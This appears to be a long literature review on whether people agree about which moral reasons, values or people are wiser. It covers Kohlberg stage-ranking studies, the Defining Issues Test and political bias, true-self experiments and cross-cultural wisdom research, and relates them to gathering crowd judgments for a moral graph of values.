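| Group | Number | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian students, about 14 | 103 | 0.34 |
| Russian students, about 16 | 93 | 0.42 |
| Dutch students, 1999 cohort | 278 | 0.53 |
| Dutch students, 1998 cohort | 275 | 0.59 |

Boom and colleagues found no order that fitted the data better than the one stage theory predicts. But only 2 of the 749 participants ranked the stages in the same order in all three sets.

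If everyone ranked the two lowest statements correctly and ordered the other seven at random, the average correlation with the predicted order would be 0.53. If they placed only the lowest correctly, it would be 0.30. The Dutch students could therefore have produced their figures without recognising nine levels of wisdom, or even five, and the younger Russians could have produced theirs by recognising little more than the worst reason.

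To see where the order held, the researchers let the gaps between stages vary, placing the stages on a line at the positions that made the average correlation as high as possible. They illustrate the method with 50 imaginary people sorting four stages, of whom 47 put stage 1 first while many mix up stages 3 and 4. The best positions are −1.66, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.66, and the correlation rises to 0.92, nearly all of it due to the distance between stage 1 and the other three.

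For the Dutch students, the positions rose clearly from stage 1 to stage 4 and then levelled off, with no significant difference between stages 4 and 5. For the Russians, they levelled off at stage 3. The step between stages 4 and 5 was also smaller than the theory predicts, and Boom and colleagues don't explain why.

Boom and colleagues report only how well students agreed with Kohlberg's order, but we can estimate roughly how well they agreed with each other. If each student's ranking correlates 0.59 with Kohlberg's order, two students' rankings should correlate at about 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35, or somewhat more if they also depart from that order in similar ways. For the 14-year-olds, the same calculation gives about 0.12. These correlations are low, but by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of 275 rankings that correlate at 0.35 is almost perfectly reliable. This explains how the two Dutch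 cohorts could produce nearly the same average pattern while individual students differed so much.

### Does the DIT find the same order?

Many more people have taken the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which Rest developed in the 1970s as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) defend the test by arguing that people can recognise good reasoning more easily than they can produce it. People rarely give postconventional reasons in interviews but often select them on the DIT.

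The test has six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each followed by 12 short questions a person might consider. One is "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld", which represents stage 4. Another is whether it is natural for a loving husband to care enough to steal. The person rates each question's importance on a five-point scale and then ranks the four most important.

The traditional P score is based on the ranking. A postconventional item earns four points if it is ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth, and other items earn nothing. Someone who ranks postconventional items first and third in one dilemma gets 6 points out of 10, and the P score is the percentage of points earned over all six dilemmas. A newer score, N2, also counts how far the person rates the lowest-stage items below the highest-stage ones. Rest and colleagues now describe three overlapping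 ways of thinking, based on personal interests, on maintaining norms and on postconventional ideals, instead of six separate stages. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a shorter version of the test with new dilemmas and a better check for careless answers.

A high score therefore shows that someone agrees with the test's designers about what matters, not that people in general rank the items in stage order. Mark Davison, Stephen Robbins and David Swanson looked for that order in 1978 and reported that the ratings broadly followed Kohlberg's stages. But the oldest of their four groups consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who had unusual practice with this kind of question.

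Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the analysis with 234 people in three age groups of 78. The adults were mostly graduate students in education. Hofmann and colleagues reasoned that if the stages form an ordered series, ratings for neighbouring stages should correlate more strongly than ratings for distant ones. The results partly fit this prediction. Stage 3 ratings correlated 0.63 with stage 4 and 0.37 with stage 6, but stage 2 ratings correlated about equally with every stage from 3 (0.40) to 6 (0.34), and three of the six stages did not fit the pattern. The ratings clearly failed a second test, which looked for the two underlying dimensions that an ordered series should produce.

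For a third test they placed the stages on a single scale, where the values should have risen with each stage:

| Stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5A | 5B | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale value | −2.56 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.54 | −3.44 | 3.45 |

Kohlberg split stage 5 into two parts, and 5B ended up below stage 2. Without 5B, the values rise with each stage, though stages 3, 4 and 5A are close together. The scale also didn't separate older people from younger ones, as it should have. The oldest group averaged 0.02 and the youngest 0.03. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of any order, and they blamed the DIT rather than Kohlberg's theory.

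They may be right, because importance differs from wisdom. Someone might rate Heinz's love for his wife as very important to his decision and still think that an appeal to rights is the wiser argument. The DIT items also cover varied subjects, whereas Boom and colleagues held the subject nearly constant. Still, the failure suggests that the order may appear only when researchers ask for it directly and use carefully matched statements.

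Boom and Molenaar (1989), in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, tried to explain the mixed DIT results. In their model, people rate statements below their own stage in order, but rate all statements above it much alike. A sample with many advanced reasoners would then show more of the stage order, which could be why the seminarians and philosophers mattered. Boom and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the support for this model was not strong and that nobody else had replicated it.

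### Do higher reasons just sound more educated?

Students who hear the words "simplistic" and "high-minded" may judge reasons by how sophisticated they sound instead of how moral they are. People could correctly rank a reason about equal rights above one about punishment by recognizing which one sounds like a child's. The anthropologist Richard Shweder made a related objection, that answers in moral reasoning tasks reflect familiarity with one's culture and not a developing logic of justice.

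Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in DIT scores in large mixed samples. But they also report that scores still predict other things, such as the effects of moral education, after researchers allow for verbal ability, and that people with higher scores understand moral arguments better, with correlations in the 0.60s. Both findings count against the idea that high scorers are only choosing impressive phrases, but they don't rule it out, because people learn both the arguments and the phrases through education.

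The levelling off in the sorting task counts against the simplest version of the objection, that students merely rewarded lofty language. If they had, they should have gone on separating stage 4 from stage 5, provided the language kept getting loftier. A better test would use a polished statement that appeals to fear of prison and a blunt one that says anybody's life is worth more than anybody's money. If people still ranked the blunt one higher, they would be responding to the reason. Matching the statements for length and grammar isn't enough, because one could still say "punished" and the other "dignity".

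### Reasons above a person's own level

Boom and colleagues prefer the explanation they had predicted, that people can order only the stages they have already been through. They support this with results from participants grouped by their scores on a separate multiple-choice test of moral reasoning. The average correlation with Kohlberg's order was 0.33 in the lowest group, 0.48 in the middle group and 0.62 in the highest. The higher groups also kept placing each stage above the previous one until later in Kohlberg's sequence.

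This evidence is partly circular, as the researchers recognise, because people score higher on both the multiple-choice test and the sorting task by choosing reasons that Kohlberg ranked highly. They answer that the same shift appears between school and university students, who were not grouped by test score. But those groups also differ in country and age, and the Russians sorted paper cards in a fixed order, while the Dutch saw the statements on a computer in random order. Within the 1998 Dutch cohort, aged 18 to 58, older students did no better than younger ones. Boom and colleagues suggest that the students were too similar for age to matter.

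This account can explain the earlier preference studies. A girl at stage 3 may rank every higher-stage reason above the ones she has outgrown, and so seem to prefer the highest stage she hears, even if she can't say which of those higher-stage reasons is best.

People may instead disagree about the highest reasons because those reasons have no clear order. Critics have argued that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is partly political, and Boom and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule this out. Deciding between the two explanations would require a large group of people who already reason postconventionally. If they also disagreed about the highest reasons, lack of understanding would be an unlikely explanation. Boom and colleagues had few such people and say they are hard to find.

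If raters lack experience of the better values, a developer collecting wiser-than judgments could look for more experienced raters, but they will not produce an agreed order if the values have none. In either case, ordinary raters would be more reliable at rejecting a crude value than at choosing between two good ones, and the ranking at the top of a moral graph depends on choices between good values.

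### When the reasons support different actions

The sorting task kept the action fixed, but people usually hear moral reasons attached to conclusions they like or dislike. Nisan and Koriat examined how that affects the reasons people give. They had 49 Israeli pupils aged 16 and 17 decide what was right in a series of dilemmas. Four weeks later the pupils reread eight of them, now with the main character's decision included, and had to give the best justification they could for it. The character had done what the pupil thought right in half of these dilemmas and the opposite in the other half.

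Judges who did not know the pupils' opinions scored the justifications by stage. Justifications averaged 336 points when the pupil agreed with the decision and 313 when the pupil disagreed, on a scale where 100 points equal one stage. Nisan and Koriat suggest that people choose the action for which they can find the highest-stage reasons. The pupils may equally have chosen a side first and then worked harder on justifying it, or thought about it longer over the month.

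The gap is only about a quarter of a stage, and opinion did not outweigh every other influence. In each of the eight dilemmas, one action drew higher-stage reasons from both the pupils who favoured it and those who opposed it. Yet on average only 55% of the pupils thought that action was right, so a vote on what the character should do would have been a poor guide to which side had the better reasons.

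## Do people call wiser whatever they already value?

People may well call wiser whatever they already value when the values are politically contested. Psychologists have found that American liberals and conservatives each see more of a person's "true self" in a change towards their own side's values. If people use "wiser" in the same way, a developer who asks which of two values is wiser is only learning which one people prefer. But the psychologists asked about the true self, not wisdom, and they found much more agreement about clearer cases, such as someone who stops mistreating minorities.

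Critics have raised a similar suspicion about the DIT, arguing that its designers mistook their own political outlook for moral maturity.

### Changes for better and worse

People often talk as if everyone had a true self underneath their habits and the influence of others. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) examined what people count as part of it. In their first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed. For example, some read about a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read that he had changed in the opposite direction. Participants then chose whether the change came from his true self, his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or other people) or neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was for the better.

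*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the study with 803 Americans. Reviewers approved the plan before Lee and Feldman collected data, so they could not change their hypotheses to fit the results. Each participant judged four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a new preference for dogs over cats. On average, participants attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, 54% of the bad ones and just over a third of the neutral ones.

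The effect was about half as large as in the original study. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers is associated with the kind of change, fell from 0.39 to 0.20. The effect also varied by case. For alcoholism, 65% credited the true self with a change for the better and 35% with a change for the worse. The pattern reversed for a boss (44% for the better and 59% for the worse), perhaps because people think power reveals character.

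Each of these changes appeared in both directions, so a general liking for stories of change cannot explain the difference. Participants were responding to where the person ended up. But nearly everyone agreed about which endings were good, so the first study provides little evidence about what happens when people disagree.

### Changes that divide liberals and conservatives

In their second study, Newman and colleagues asked 201 participants about politically loaded changes in a person's way of life, and Lee and Feldman asked 803 participants about similar ones. Four changes were towards conservative values: from homosexual to heterosexual, from unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheist to religious, and from promiscuous to monogamous. The other four were towards liberal values: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexist to egalitarian, from greedy to generous, and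 from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life.

Lee and Feldman report these averages:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
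| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both sides favoured their own values by a similar margin, 1.22 points for liberals and 1.06 for conservatives. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the original study, whereas effects usually shrink when researchers repeat a study with more people. American politics may have become more divided between the two studies. The original study also made everyone choose between liberal and conservative, while Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, which probably removed many people with weak political leanings from the comparison.

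Conservatives and liberals disagreed much more about the conservative changes than about the liberal ones. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about an 80% chance that a random conservative would rate the conservative changes higher than a random liberal would, but only about a 61% chance that the liberal would rate the liberal changes higher. Even people who called themselves extremely conservative gave the liberal changes an average rating of 5.54, above the midpoint.

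This is probably because some of the "liberal" changes are hardly partisan, since few conservatives prefer greed to generosity. When Lee and Feldman asked how political each change seemed, on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), the move to generosity averaged 34 and the move to supporting the environment 60. A researcher could therefore find broad agreement or deep division by choosing different changes. The moral graph's arrows, which are mostly about how to give advice, are closer to the move to generosity.

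These political changes appeared in one direction only, so we don't know whether the liberals who rated the conservative changes 4.89 would have rated a loss of faith any higher than a conversion. Conservatives also gave higher ratings overall (6.10 against 5.50), so part of the gap on the conservative changes may come from how the two groups use the scale.

### Which side of a conflicted man is really him?

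The third study in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) was about a man whose feelings conflict with his belief. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for anyone who has gay sex but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that doing so is wrong. Participants said whether his belief was part of his true self.

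Liberals tended to count the man's belief as part of his true self when he believed homosexuality was acceptable, but not when he believed it was wrong. Conservatives tended to do the opposite. Someone who identifies the self with reflection should count the belief in both versions, and someone who identifies it with feeling should count it in neither. The man's psychology had the same structure in both versions, so participants seem to have used their own view of homosexuality to decide what belonged to his true self.

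This is the most striking of the three results and the least tested. Lee and Feldman left the study out, partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States.

The same problem can affect judgments about what a person values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe discuss a 2009 experiment about a man called Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination and acts on that feeling. In another version, Jim believes in discrimination but feels pulled towards equality. In both versions, he wishes the feeling would go away. People tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination but that the second did value equality.

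Suppose two raters read about a father who believes in strict discipline but keeps giving in when his son wants to look at the stars. One rater may think the father already values curiosity, and the other may think he is only being weak. If he then gives up on discipline, the first rater sees him becoming clearer about a value he already had, while the second sees him abandoning his only value. The raters are therefore judging different value transitions, even though they read the same text.

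### Agreement across four countries

*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, tested whether people see goodness in the true self only because they are optimists or because they are American. The researchers first measured how much 280 Americans distrusted other people. The more distrustful participants were more likely to predict that a reformed character would slip back into bad behaviour. But even the most distrustful rated improvements as truer to the person than deteriorations (5.92 versus 4.10 on a nine-point scale).

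The researchers then gave the 12 changes from the first study to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. After they removed those who failed an attention check, 551 remained. The pattern was much the same in all four countries. Partial eta squared for the choice between true and surface self was 0.38 in the United States, 0.29 in Colombia and Russia, and 0.27 in Singapore. The samples do not represent their countries, because the participants outside the United States came from universities and the check removed 40% of the Singaporeans.

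Students in Bogotá and Novosibirsk may have agreed where American liberals and conservatives did not because the studies asked about different things. The international study asked about things like respect for minorities, which most people everywhere regard as an improvement. Americans disagreed when researchers asked about religion, patriotism and sex. In both cases people may be using their own values, and the result looks like consensus when those values coincide.

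### Someone can become wiser without becoming truer to themselves

None of these experiments asked whether anyone had become wiser, and people can answer that question differently from one about the true self. A recovering alcoholic may believe that deep down he will always want a drink, and that it is wise to know this about himself. In the alcoholism case, about a third of Lee and Feldman's participants did not credit the true self with the change for the better, yet on average those participants rated the change as clearly good.

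The definition of the surface self widens the gap because it includes whatever a person has learned from society or others, and learning from others is one of the most common ways to become wiser. In GPT-4's story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator changes after chatting with a friend about astronomy. A participant could reasonably attribute that change to the surface self and still call the narrator wiser.

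The true-self vignettes also said only that a person used to do one thing and now does another, without giving reasons, so participants had little to judge except the two ways of life. The stories in the moral graph experiment explained what the narrator had noticed and why it mattered. People may rely less on their own values when they have reasons to weigh. Nisan and Koriat's study offers a little support for this, since pupils justified a decision only slightly better when they agreed with it, although they were writing reasons rather than judging a change.

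No published experiment appears to have asked liberals and conservatives whether political changes of heart like these made someone wiser. The true-self results make it likely that the two sides would differ, but they give no good estimate of how much.

### Taking the DIT as a radical

A similar suspicion applies to the DIT, because its P score rewards postconventional considerations and gives no credit for upholding the law. Conservatives generally care more than liberals about order and authority, so the scoring might penalise them for their politics.

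Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone made this argument in 1983. They concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, 1999). They had left-wing, moderate and right-wing students take the test first as themselves, and then as they thought an extreme conservative or an extreme radical would. When right-wing students answered as a radical, their postconventional scores went up.

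If a low score meant that someone could not yet reason at a higher stage, a change of instructions should not have raised it. Emler's team concluded that conservatives could pick the "higher" answers but chose not to, because those answers did not express their politics. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, ran a similar test with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and interpreted the results the same way. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) later framed the question as whether a person's level of moral reasoning shapes their politics, or whether people choose the form of reasoning that best expresses their political identity.

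The role-play result is evidence against the DIT, but it isn't conclusive. The test asks people to choose from a list, and a conservative student can guess that a radical would choose the items about rights without being able to explain why those rights matter. Asking the students to defend their choices as a radical would have been more informative. If right-wing students had argued as well as left-wing ones, a gap in ability could not explain their lower scores.

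### What the test's defenders replied

The DIT's defenders accept that scores correlate with political views but deny that politics explains the scores (Thoma, 1999, *What does the DIT measure?*). Narvaez and colleagues cite more than 400 publications, including some that link scores to education and to understanding of moral arguments. The link with education is weaker evidence than it looks, because more educated people often have more liberal attitudes too. The link with understanding is harder to explain by politics.

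Narvaez and colleagues also argue that postconventional reasoning is not exclusive to the left. They define it as appealing to ideals that people can share and that are open to public scrutiny and debate, and they say this covers "right-wing communitarian philosophers" such as Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer. Walzer is an odd example, since he spent decades as an editor of the left-wing magazine *Dissent*. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, would be a better test of their claim. He argued that old customs contain more wisdom than any one generation can put into words. That is a considered reason for deferring to tradition, but someone who followed it might well choose the DIT items that represent stage 4.

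The researchers also collected new data from two churches of about 300 members each in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–St Paul. One was a conservative Baptist congregation and the other a liberal United Church of Christ congregation. The 50 Baptists with complete answers had an average P score of 32, and the 46 members of the liberal church averaged 42, although the Baptists were better educated. Across both churches, people who said they were more conservative tended to have lower P scores (a correlation of −0.47).

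Narvaez and colleagues then tried to predict people's opinions on civil liberties, including free speech, abortion and euthanasia. Church membership alone accounted for 27% of the variation. A combination of P scores, political self-description and religious fundamentalism accounted for 62%, and P scores improved the prediction even when the other two were already included. When the researchers applied the same formula to 62 university students, it accounted for 59%.

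They conclude that moral judgment and ideology are separate but work together. The figures do show that the DIT measures something that a political label doesn't. But the label came from a single question with five possible answers, which is a crude measure of politics. A DIT item about rights may just measure political opinion more finely than the word "conservative" does, so Emler could have predicted the same result. The two questionnaires also overlap in subject, since one of the DIT's dilemmas concerns a doctor and a dying patient who wants to end her life.

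### How closely do scores follow politics?

Reviews differ greatly on how strongly DIT scores are linked to politics. Narvaez and colleagues mention a review of 37 statistically significant associations between DIT scores and liberal attitudes, most of them correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. These figures exaggerate the typical correlation because they leave out studies that found no significant association.

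Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 14 studies published between 1999 and 2018, with 12,814 participants. The average correlation was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.01), so conservatives scored very slightly lower. In a population split evenly between liberals and conservatives, a random liberal would outscore a random conservative about 54% of the time. If the correlation were −0.50, that figure would be about 79%.

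The link between politics and DIT scores is probably weak in some groups and strong in others, such as the two churches. The average correlation was −0.07, compared with 0.24 for academic ability in the same review. If that average applied to every group, it would be hard to argue that the DIT mainly measures politics. But the 14 studies differed far more than chance would explain, and large studies gave significantly different results from small ones. They also measured politics in different ways, from a three-point label to a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Some scales ran from liberal to conservative and others ran the opposite way, so the average is meaningful only if the researchers aligned the scales before combining the results.

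Researchers disagree even about individual results. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* describes a 115-student study prompted by an earlier finding of political bias. It suggests the bias came from the seven-point scale used to classify people's politics.

A correlation alone cannot show whether a test is biased. Conservatives might score lower on a fair test, or the same on an unfair one. Psychometricians therefore compare people who have the same overall score but belong to different groups, and look for items the groups answer differently. Hyemin Han did this in 2023 for a short version of the DIT and found no item with a practically important bias by sex, politics or religion. This is evidence that no single question is unfair. But the method compares each item with the rest of the test, so it would miss a bias if all the postconventional items appealed more to liberals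 by the same amount.

### Did Kohlberg's scale rank women lower?

The psychologist Carol Gilligan made a similar charge about women. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she objected that Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys and then used those stages to judge everyone. She compared two 11-year-olds' answers about Heinz. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy said he shouldn't, because he might go to jail and his wife might then get sicker with nobody to look after her. Amy thought the couple should talk it over and find another way to get the money.

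Jake's answer scored about a stage higher than Amy's. Gilligan argued that the two were reasoning about different things, not that Amy was less developed. Amy was reasoning about care and relationships, which Kohlberg's system placed mostly at stage 3, and Jake about rights, which it placed higher.

Reviews soon found little evidence that women score lower. In 1984 Lawrence Walker found that most studies using Kohlberg's interviews showed no significant difference between the sexes, and that where men did better, they often had more education or higher-status jobs. Stephen Thoma's 1986 review of the Defining Issues Test found no meaningful difference either, though women scored slightly higher. In 2000 a review by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found that women used care reasoning somewhat more than men, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning somewhat more, by 0.19. With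 a gap of 0.28, a random woman would use more care reasoning than a random man about 58% of the time.

So Gilligan was largely wrong about women's scores, but the reviews don't refute her objection to the scale. Women could match men's scores by giving reasons that earn points, even if the scale undervalued the reasons some of them would rather have given. Finding out whether Amy's answer is less mature than Jake's requires comparing their two answers rather than the average scores of girls and boys.

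The same applies to a moral graph. If men and women both rank a value about fairness above one about care, that is some evidence for the ranking. Equal scores for men and women are no evidence for it when a researcher has already built the ranking into the scoring.

### Judging the same change in both directions

A better experiment would extend the reversed-story test to politics, with half of the readers on each side judging a value transition and the other half judging its reverse. One story might describe a woman who used to decide by her church's teaching and now decides by her own conscience. The other would describe the opposite change, with equally good reasons. The share of readers who say she became wiser should then depend on what they are judging:

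| What readers judge by | Liberals, towards conscience | Liberals, towards church | Conservatives, towards conscience | Conservatives, towards church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How appealing the story is | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Their own side's values | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| A ranking both sides share | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% |

For each side, the first figure minus the second is zero if people only like the story. If each side backs its own values, the difference is 60 points for liberals and −60 for conservatives. If the two sides share a ranking, it is 60 for liberals and 40 for conservatives.

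To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, researchers would need about 145 readers in each of the four groups, or 580 for one pair of values. The 1,500 votes in the moral graph experiment would have been enough for only two pairs. Researchers could use fewer readers per pair by testing many pairs and combining the results, but they would learn less about each pair.

Even if both sides rank conscience as wiser than the church's teaching, they might do so only because they prefer it. Researchers should therefore ask people beforehand which of the two values they would rather live by. The most informative readers are those who prefer the church's teaching. If 60% of them approve of the move to conscience and only 30% approve of the move back, many of them judge a value wiser than the one they prefer. If they nearly always side with their own preference, asking which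 value is wiser adds little to asking which one they prefer.

Raters cannot leave their own views out entirely. Anyone who sincerely says that conscience is wiser believes that it is, just as anyone who calls a proof valid believes that its conclusion follows. The important question is whether their belief depends on reasons. Researchers could test this by keeping the two values fixed and changing what leads the woman from one to the other. In one version, she turns to her conscience after seeing the church's teaching hurt a friend, and in another, she does so because her new colleagues laugh at churchgoers. If raters approve equally of both changes, they are judging only which value she ended up with.

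## Do people in different cultures recognise the same people as wise?

People from Morocco to Japan give similar answers when asked to compare a scientist, a teacher and a 12-year-old, though liberals and conservatives may disagree about whether a convert has become wiser. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in eight regions of the world placed ten people in nearly the same positions for how reflective they seemed. The regional results were less alike for who was attentive to feelings. These are averages, and individuals within one country can disagree a good deal about what wisdom is. Judging people also differs from judging values, since two people can admire the same doctor and still disagree about what she should care about most.

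### What people mean by wisdom

The simplest way to study ideas of wisdom is to ask people to rate or sort descriptions of a wise person. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) conclude from such surveys that the word "wisdom" has a widely shared meaning. People associate it with an exceptional understanding of life, a balance of intellect and feeling, good advice and good intentions.

People disagree about how much each part of wisdom matters. Glück and Bluck (2011), in *Laypeople's conceptions of wisdom and its development*, analysed questionnaires from 1,955 readers of the German magazine *GEO*, who rated the importance of eight possible features of wisdom. The readers fell into two groups, which both considered knowledge and life experience central. One group, with 62% of readers, gave similar weight to empathy and concern for others, while the other 38% thought these mattered less.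 Two readers picked at random would therefore belong to different groups 47% of the time. The division may be less sharp than this suggests, because the statistical method sorts people into groups even when their answers vary gradually.

Age made more difference than sex. The group that put less weight on empathy included 68% of readers aged 11 to 20, 51% of those in their twenties and about 35% of those over 30. It included 41% of men and 35% of women. The readers were unusually well educated and had chosen to answer a magazine questionnaire, so the percentages may not hold for Germans in general.

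Takahashi and Bordia (2000), in *The concept of wisdom*, asked Americans, Australians, Indians and Japanese how similar seven words were, including "wise", "aged" and "intuitive". The Americans and Australians grouped "wise" with "experienced" and "knowledgeable", while the Indians and Japanese grouped it with "discreet". Kasuga, Sato and Takahashi (2021), in *Japanese People's Conceptualization of Wisdom*, interviewed 15 middle-aged and older Japanese adults, who emphasised harmony with others, including courtesy, gratitude and humility.

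These findings led many psychologists to expect that East Asians would recognise different people as wise. But the interviews had no comparison group, and the results of a study of seven words depend heavily on how the words are translated. Also, a Japanese woman who associates wisdom with discretion and an American who associates it with knowledge may still choose the same neighbour as wise, if the neighbour is both discreet and knowledgeable.

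### How well do raters agree on a wise answer?

Other psychologists give people a problem and have raters score the answers. The best-known method is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Baltes and colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In one task, participants say what a person could consider and do after realising they have not achieved what they once wanted to. Raters score a transcript of each answer on five criteria.

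Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, used this task with 94 Austrians. Ten students, trained with the official manual, scored the answers from 1 to 7, two students to each criterion:

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Correlation between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | Good strategies for handling life's problems | 0.72 |
| Factual knowledge | Understanding of people and how lives unfold | 0.68 |
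| Value relativism | Accepting that people have different values | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising and coping with what nobody can know | 0.53 |
| Lifespan contextualism | Considering a person's age and circumstances | 0.47 |

The total score was more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently a set of ratings measures one thing, was 0.85 for the ten ratings. That corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.36 between two ratings, although most pairs of raters scored different criteria. Glück and colleagues note that other studies reported better agreement and suggest that middle-aged academics may be better raters than students.

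These figures come from trained raters, so they are little evidence of how well untrained people would agree. Baltes and Staudinger write that many people can reach a high consensus "after some training". Training teaches raters to apply the same definition, but someone asking the public which value is wiser wants to know what people think without being given a definition.

Hu, Ferrari and colleagues (2017), in *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, tried a quicker version with 30 Chinese undergraduates. On camera, the students advised an imaginary friend who dreams of becoming a singer but sings badly and is no longer young, and an imaginary teacher who feels that life is meaningless because he never realised his dream. Their answers lasted 88 seconds on average. Twenty graduate students trained with the Berlin manual judged the videos, half using the Berlin criteria and half using five criteria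 drawn from interviews about wisdom with Chinese adults.

For the singer, alpha was above 0.60 for each pair of raters using the Berlin criteria, which means a correlation above about 0.43. For the teacher, agreement was too low on most criteria for the researchers to calculate a score. They suspect that undergraduates had never advised a teacher and might consider it improper. The graduate students disagreed even about the singer on one Chinese criterion, detachment from worldly concerns. Two men in their thirties replaced them and reached an alpha of 0.83. Raters may need life experience to recognise certain kinds of wisdom, although two replacements are too few to establish that.

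Scores on the Berlin and Chinese criteria correlated at 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.87 after Hu and colleagues dropped a Chinese criterion called "positive mindset", which rewarded answers such as urging a friend to strive fearlessly for his dream. Answers that scored well on it tended to score poorly on two of the Berlin criteria, value relativism (−0.40) and lifespan contextualism (−0.47). The researchers concluded that a positive mindset may not be part of Chinese wisdom. But the criterion came from what Chinese adults had said about wisdom, and perseverance is much closer to a value than most of the other criteria.

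People responding to a newspaper and radio appeal had nominated half of the 94 Austrians as wise. Trained raters gave these nominees an average score of 3.17 on the Berlin task, compared with 2.62 for the others. A randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen non-nominee about 65% of the time, though part of that advantage reflects the nominees' better education and vocabulary.

Different tests of wisdom also pick out different people. Glück and colleagues found that Berlin scores correlated at only 0.23 to 0.30 with three self-report questionnaires. If two tests correlate at 0.25, only about one in five people in the top tenth on one will be in the top tenth on the other. A developer who recruited a panel of wise people instead of asking the public would get a largely different panel from each test.

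### Ten people facing a hard choice

Rudnev and colleagues asked ordinary participants to judge people instead of scoring answers. Between 2019 and 2021, they collected data from 16 samples totalling 2,707 people, who spoke 13 languages. The paper's title refers to twelve countries, but the listed samples come from eleven: Canada, the United States, Ecuador, Peru, Slovakia, Morocco, South Africa, India, China, Japan and South Korea. They grouped the samples into eight regions, in some cases because a sample was too small to analyse alone.

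The ten people, or "targets", were a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, a 75-year-old, a 45-year-old, a 12-year-old and the participant. Earlier research had identified most of these types of people as examples of wisdom. The 12-year-old and the 45-year-old served as comparisons. Each target had a locally appropriate name and a short description. For example, the scientist was described as gathering information about plants, animals and people to make sense of the world.

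Each participant was randomly assigned one target and compared it with the other nine. For example, someone assigned the teacher might judge whether the teacher was more or less likely than the scientist to think logically, or to care for others' feelings, when making a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer. Participants rated 19 such characteristics for each pair on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely", making 171 comparisons in a full set. Participants in Japan and in two Indian samples did a shorter version with five targets. Everyone then rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each target was.

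In some countries, people tend to give high ratings to everything, which is a common problem in international surveys. Comparing targets in pairs deals with this because nobody can rate the teacher and the scientist as each more logical than the other.

### Reflection and attention to feelings

The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding characteristics that rise and fall together. They set aside three of the 19 characteristics and found that the other 16 formed two groups. The first, which they called Reflective Orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, Socio-Emotional Awareness, covers caring for others' feelings, attending to one's own, considering other perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong.

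Before comparing regions, the researchers had to check that the two dimensions meant the same thing in each. Each characteristic has a "loading", which measures how closely it follows a dimension. If "think logically" loaded on reflection in Peru but on awareness in China, a high score for reflection would describe different kinds of people in the two countries. When loadings are equal across groups, the measure has "metric invariance".

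Researchers test for it by forcing the loadings to be equal everywhere and seeing how much worse the model fits the data. When Rudnev and colleagues did this for all 16 characteristics, a standard index of fit fell from 0.922 to 0.901, about twice the drop that researchers usually accept. When they let three characteristics vary between regions, it fell only to 0.912. This result is called partial invariance, because only thirteen of the 16 characteristics had similar loadings across the regions.

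The three were considering someone else's perspective, paying attention to what nature or divinity is telling one, and awareness of bodily expressions. In China, considering someone else's perspective was strongly associated with Socio-Emotional Awareness and had a slight negative association with reflection. In India, it was associated with reflection and had almost no association with awareness. Paying attention to nature or divinity stood out in the Meitei sample from India and the Zulu and Sepedi samples from South Africa.

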